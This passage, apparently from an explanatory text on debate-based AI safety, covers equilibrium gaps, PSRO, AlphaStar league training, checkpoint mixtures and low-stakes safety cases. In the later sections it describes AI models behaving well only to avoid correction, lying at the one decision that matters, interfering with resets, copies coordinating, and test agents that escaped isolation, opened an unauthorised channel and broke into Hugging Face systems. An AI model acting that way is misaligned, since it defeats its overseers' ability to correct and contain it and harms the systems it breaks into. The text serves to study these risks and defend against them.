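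Hoeffding's inequality allows for payoffs that vary as much as their range permits. If their standard deviation were only 0.01, about 67 million debates would be enough to estimate an average to within 2.4 millionths. Payoffs in prover-estimator debate might vary fairly little if the estimator's final probabilities were usually close to the human verdict, but noisy judges would make the payoffs vary more.

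No statistical method can avoid this problem in general. Zhang and Sandholm give the example of choosing between a certain payoff of one half and a gamble that pays 1 with a probability slightly above or below one half. If the probability differs from one half by ε, telling which option is better takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, and with fewer samples any method may recommend the wrong one. Checking a protocol that tolerates a gap ten times larger therefore takes about a hundredth as many debates.

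## What can developers change when training stops short of equilibrium?

Developers can train models against a wider range of opponents, let one player learn faster than the other, or deploy a mixture of checkpoints instead of the last one. These changes may shrink the equilibrium gap, but they don't prove that it is small enough. Developers can also accept a larger gap if they deploy the model only where a few errors can't do much harm. They can combine all of these measures with optimistic and regularised learning rules that help the last iterate converge, and with protocols that make honesty a dominant strategy.

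### Training against a population

A model that plays only its current opponent can forget how to beat earlier ones. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that saves every policy and trains new ones against a mixture of them:

1. Each player starts with one policy, which acts at random.
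2. Each player trains a new policy to beat a mixture of the opponent's saved policies, which stay frozen.
3. The new policies join the collection and play the existing ones, which fills in a table of average payoffs.
4. An algorithm uses the table to choose a new mixture for each player, and the process returns to step 2.

One option for step 4 is to choose an equilibrium of the small game in which the saved policies are the only choices. Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors start with rock. The best response is paper, and in the small game with only rock and paper, both players should always choose paper. The best response to that is scissors. The small game now contains all three moves, and at its equilibrium both players choose each move a third of the time. No new policy can gain anything, so the process ends at the exact equilibrium. A player that responded only to the latest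 policy would keep cycling through the three moves.

With exact best responses, this procedure always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player game, but it may have to add every possible policy first. Adding them all is easy in a game with three moves but impossible in a debate, where the policies would have to cover every possible argument. Each new policy's gain against the current mixture also gives a lower bound on the equilibrium gap.

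Lanctot and colleagues tested a parallel version of PSRO on laser tag, a game in which players score by tagging each other. They first trained pairs of players in the ordinary way, then matched players from separate training runs. The pair's total reward fell by 34% on the smallest of three maps and by 72% on the largest, so each player had adapted to its own training partner. With parallel PSRO, the losses were 5.5% and 15%. These figures measure how much the players relied on a familiar opponent, not the equilibrium gap.

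Lanctot and colleagues could calculate exploitability in Leduc poker. It fell faster at first with PSRO than with an older method that learns the average of its past play, but then levelled off at a higher value. They think this is because PSRO mixes whole policies, while the older method learns a more accurate average for situations late in the game.

PSRO also takes a lot of computation. Each new policy may have to relearn the basics of the game, and with 100 policies per player the table has 10,000 pairings. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) are recent attempts to reduce this computation.

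### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind used a related method on a much larger scale to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, compared several ways of choosing training opponents in a simplified setup:

| Training opponents | Strength rating | Win rate against the hardest past version |
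|---|---|---|
| Current self | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest ones most often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current self, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Ordinary self-play produced a strong agent, but there was usually a past version that beat it in more than half of their games. Playing all past versions equally often made the agent less likely to forget how to beat them, but it wasted many games on opponents the agent already beat. It also did little to fix rare weaknesses, because losing to one opponent among hundreds hardly changes the average win rate.

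The full league had three kinds of agent:

- **Main agents** are the ones DeepMind wanted to use. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against past players, especially those that beat them.
- **Main exploiters** trained only to beat the main agents. Once they succeeded or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and reset them to their starting policy.
- **League exploiters** looked for weaknesses that every player in the league shared.

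To compare leagues, the researchers let each one use its least exploitable mixture of agents against the others. A league of main agents alone scored 6%. Adding main exploiters raised the score to 35%, and adding league exploiters raised it to 62%. The full training run also showed little sign of cycling, since at each point the equilibrium among all the saved players gave most of the weight to recent ones.

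That equilibrium covers only the roughly 900 players in the league, so an opponent outside the league could still exploit the main agents. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players, but they played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues point out that these games didn't directly measure how easily someone could exploit an agent by playing it repeatedly. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player, said in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

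The league trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised chips, equivalent to running one chip for about 46 years. *TStarBot-X* (2020) used a smaller league of five agents. The main agent kept improving during training, but the league's strategies were much less varied and weaker than the researchers had hoped.

A population also can't find strategies that its members never try. AlphaStar's agents first learned from human games. In the simplified setup, an agent trained without human data got a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" opponent. Pretraining gives debaters a similar head start, but critics that start from the same pretrained model may share blind spots.

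A developer could adapt the league to debate by training several critics solely to beat the current solver and resetting them regularly. This would probably make the solver harder to exploit, but nine rounds of similar training didn't protect the Go program from the next attacker.

### Letting the follower learn faster

Some guarantees, including the prover-estimator theorem, concern a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a follower best-responds to a leader's strategy. If the follower learns too slowly to best-respond, the leader can earn rewards by exploiting mistakes that a well-trained follower wouldn't make. Training the follower faster keeps it closer to its best response, which reduces these rewards. Developers should therefore usually make the model they plan to deploy the slower leader and the critic or attacker the faster follower.

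In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained two small language models this way. The leader answers a prompt, and the follower reads that answer and writes an alternative. Five preference models then predict which of the two answers people would prefer. The follower gets a higher reward when the five disagree, and the leader gets a higher reward when they agree. The aim is to find comparisons that the preference models may get wrong, so that people can label them.

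The follower's learning rate was 2.5 times the leader's (0.00002 against 0.000008). Training was often unstable, so the researchers started with equal rates and raised the ratio to 2.5 over the first 50 of 500 steps. After training, 34% of the pairs caused as much disagreement as the top 10% had before. This shows that the follower had learned to find disagreement, but it doesn't measure how close the two models were to equilibrium.

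Formenti and colleagues also proved that the last iterate converges in a simpler version, where each policy is a table of probabilities and each player's objective includes a penalty for moving away from its original policy. The proof requires the product of learning rate and penalty weight to be larger for the follower than for the leader. In each step, the bound on a player's distance from equilibrium shrinks by a fraction equal to that player's product. If the products are 0.05 for the follower and 0.02 for the leader, after 100 steps the follower's bound is 0.6% of its starting value and the leader's is 13%.

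The proof doesn't cover neural networks. It also relies on a feature that prover-estimator debate lacks: the follower sees the leader's actual answer, so the best reply to that answer stays the same however the leader's policy changes.

A faster critic can also be harmful if the judge has weaknesses, because it will sooner find tricks that fool the judge. Developers may still need rules for the critic, such as word limits.

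### Deploying a mixture of checkpoints

If training circles an equilibrium, a developer can save many checkpoints and pick one at random for each use. In a two-player zero-sum game, this mixture has the same guarantee as the average iterate, which is close to equilibrium if both players kept their regret low.

When an early version of AlphaStar played two professionals, DeepMind (2019) used a mixture, choosing the agents from an equilibrium of the league. AlphaStar won all ten games. The laser tag experiments also partly support using mixtures. On the smallest map, players from different runs lost 5.5% of their reward when they used the full mixture and 14.7% when they used only its most advanced policy. But on the largest map, the single policy did slightly better.

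The guarantee assumes that the opponent doesn't know which checkpoint it is facing. If two players cycle while training on matching pennies, half of each player's checkpoints show heads and half show tails. An opponent who can't tell them apart breaks even, but one who can identify the checkpoint wins every round. If a developer draws one checkpoint per conversation, an attacker might identify it with a few test questions before attacking.

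Averaging over checkpoints also doesn't protect a user who gets a bad one. Suppose one checkpoint in 100 always lies and the others never do. The mixture lies 1% of the time, which may be well within the guarantee, but a user who asks the bad checkpoint an important question will get a false answer. An attacker who can draw a new checkpoint 100 times has a 63% chance of getting the bad one at least once. Drawing a new checkpoint for every answer would spread the lies over more users without making them less frequent.

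Removing bad checkpoints helps if the developer can recognise them, but that may be difficult on questions that people can't check. Removing other checkpoints can invalidate the guarantee. In matching pennies, removing every checkpoint that plays heads leaves a mixture that always plays tails, which is as exploitable as possible.

### Deploying where a few errors do little harm

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues allows for some mistakes by the trained model but limits the damage they can do. It applies only in a low-stakes setting, which Buhl and colleagues define, following Paul Christiano, as one where a small number of decisions can cause only a small amount of damage.

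The research agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It spends a fixed period, such as 12 hours, on a question and sends back a report. The developers then reset the data centre. Another copy of the model debates the report several times, and the developers use the report only if it passes every time.

Training also continues during deployment. The models debate every answer and action, and the developer retrains them after every k decisions with the same rewards as before. Continued training is meant to correct a model that meets unfamiliar questions, or one that behaved well in training only to avoid correction.

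Let h be the most harm that one decision can do, and T the total number of decisions. If the training objective were perfect, the total harm compared with an aligned system would be at most on the order of hk√T. If a fraction e of decisions remains wrong even after training, the bound becomes

total harm ≤ C × (hk√T + heT),

where C is a constant. The first term is the cost of waiting up to k decisions for a correction. It grows only with the square root of the number of decisions, so the cost per decision falls over time. The second term is the harm from the remaining errors, which grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

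Suppose h is 1, k is 10, e is 5% and C is 1. Over 10,000 decisions, the two terms are 1,000 and 500, but over a million decisions, they are 10,000 and 50,000. In a long deployment, the error rate remaining after training therefore matters more than the delay before retraining.

A low average error rate can still be unsafe if the model's errors are concentrated where they do the most damage. Buhl and colleagues can't tell which errors the debates will miss, so they assume the worst. At a 5% error rate, 1,000 decisions give about 50 errors, and the safety case must hold even if these are the 50 errors that would do the most harm in combination. Fifty errors are tolerable if sabotaging a research project takes at least 200 bad actions, but not if it takes 30.

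The developer also has to allow for runs with more errors than average. A model that makes no mistakes in 19 runs of 1,000 answers each and gets all 1,000 wrong in the twentieth has an average error rate of 5%. The developer therefore needs evidence about the error rate within each run. The runs also have to be separate, or errors could add up across them. Buhl and colleagues warn that a model might interfere with the resets, or that copies of it might coordinate without communicating.

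Isolation can fail. Formenti and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing in environments it had meant to isolate reached the public internet, set up an unauthorised channel among themselves and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A setting that seems low-stakes because the model is confined may become high-stakes if the model can get out.

Developers can accept a larger equilibrium gap when the stakes are low. Under the 2ε/Δ bound, tolerating errors in 5% of decisions instead of 0.01% allows a gap 500 times as large. But the acceptable gap may still be tiny, as it was in the prover-estimator example, which allowed errors on 5% of questions.

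### When a single decision can be catastrophic

In a high-stakes setting, one bad decision can cause an unacceptable outcome. At a 5% error rate, the first error comes on the 20th decision on average. Even at an error rate of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one error in 10,000 independent decisions is about 63%. Developers can't assume in the safety case that this error will be mild.

Continued training doesn't solve the problem because it corrects the model only after the harm has happened. A model could also answer honestly in every debate until the one decision where dishonesty mattered most. The developer would then need evidence that the model will behave well the first time it meets a situation, and the equilibrium theorems don't provide that evidence.

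Buhl and colleagues think the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't qualify as low-stakes. They hope that earlier systems could do useful alignment research under careful restrictions, and that the results would help make later systems safe. They also suggest having a model propose many actions and checking them before it takes any. This would allow some corrections before any harm occurs, but they expect it to solve only part of the problem, since a single error that passed the checks could still be catastrophic.
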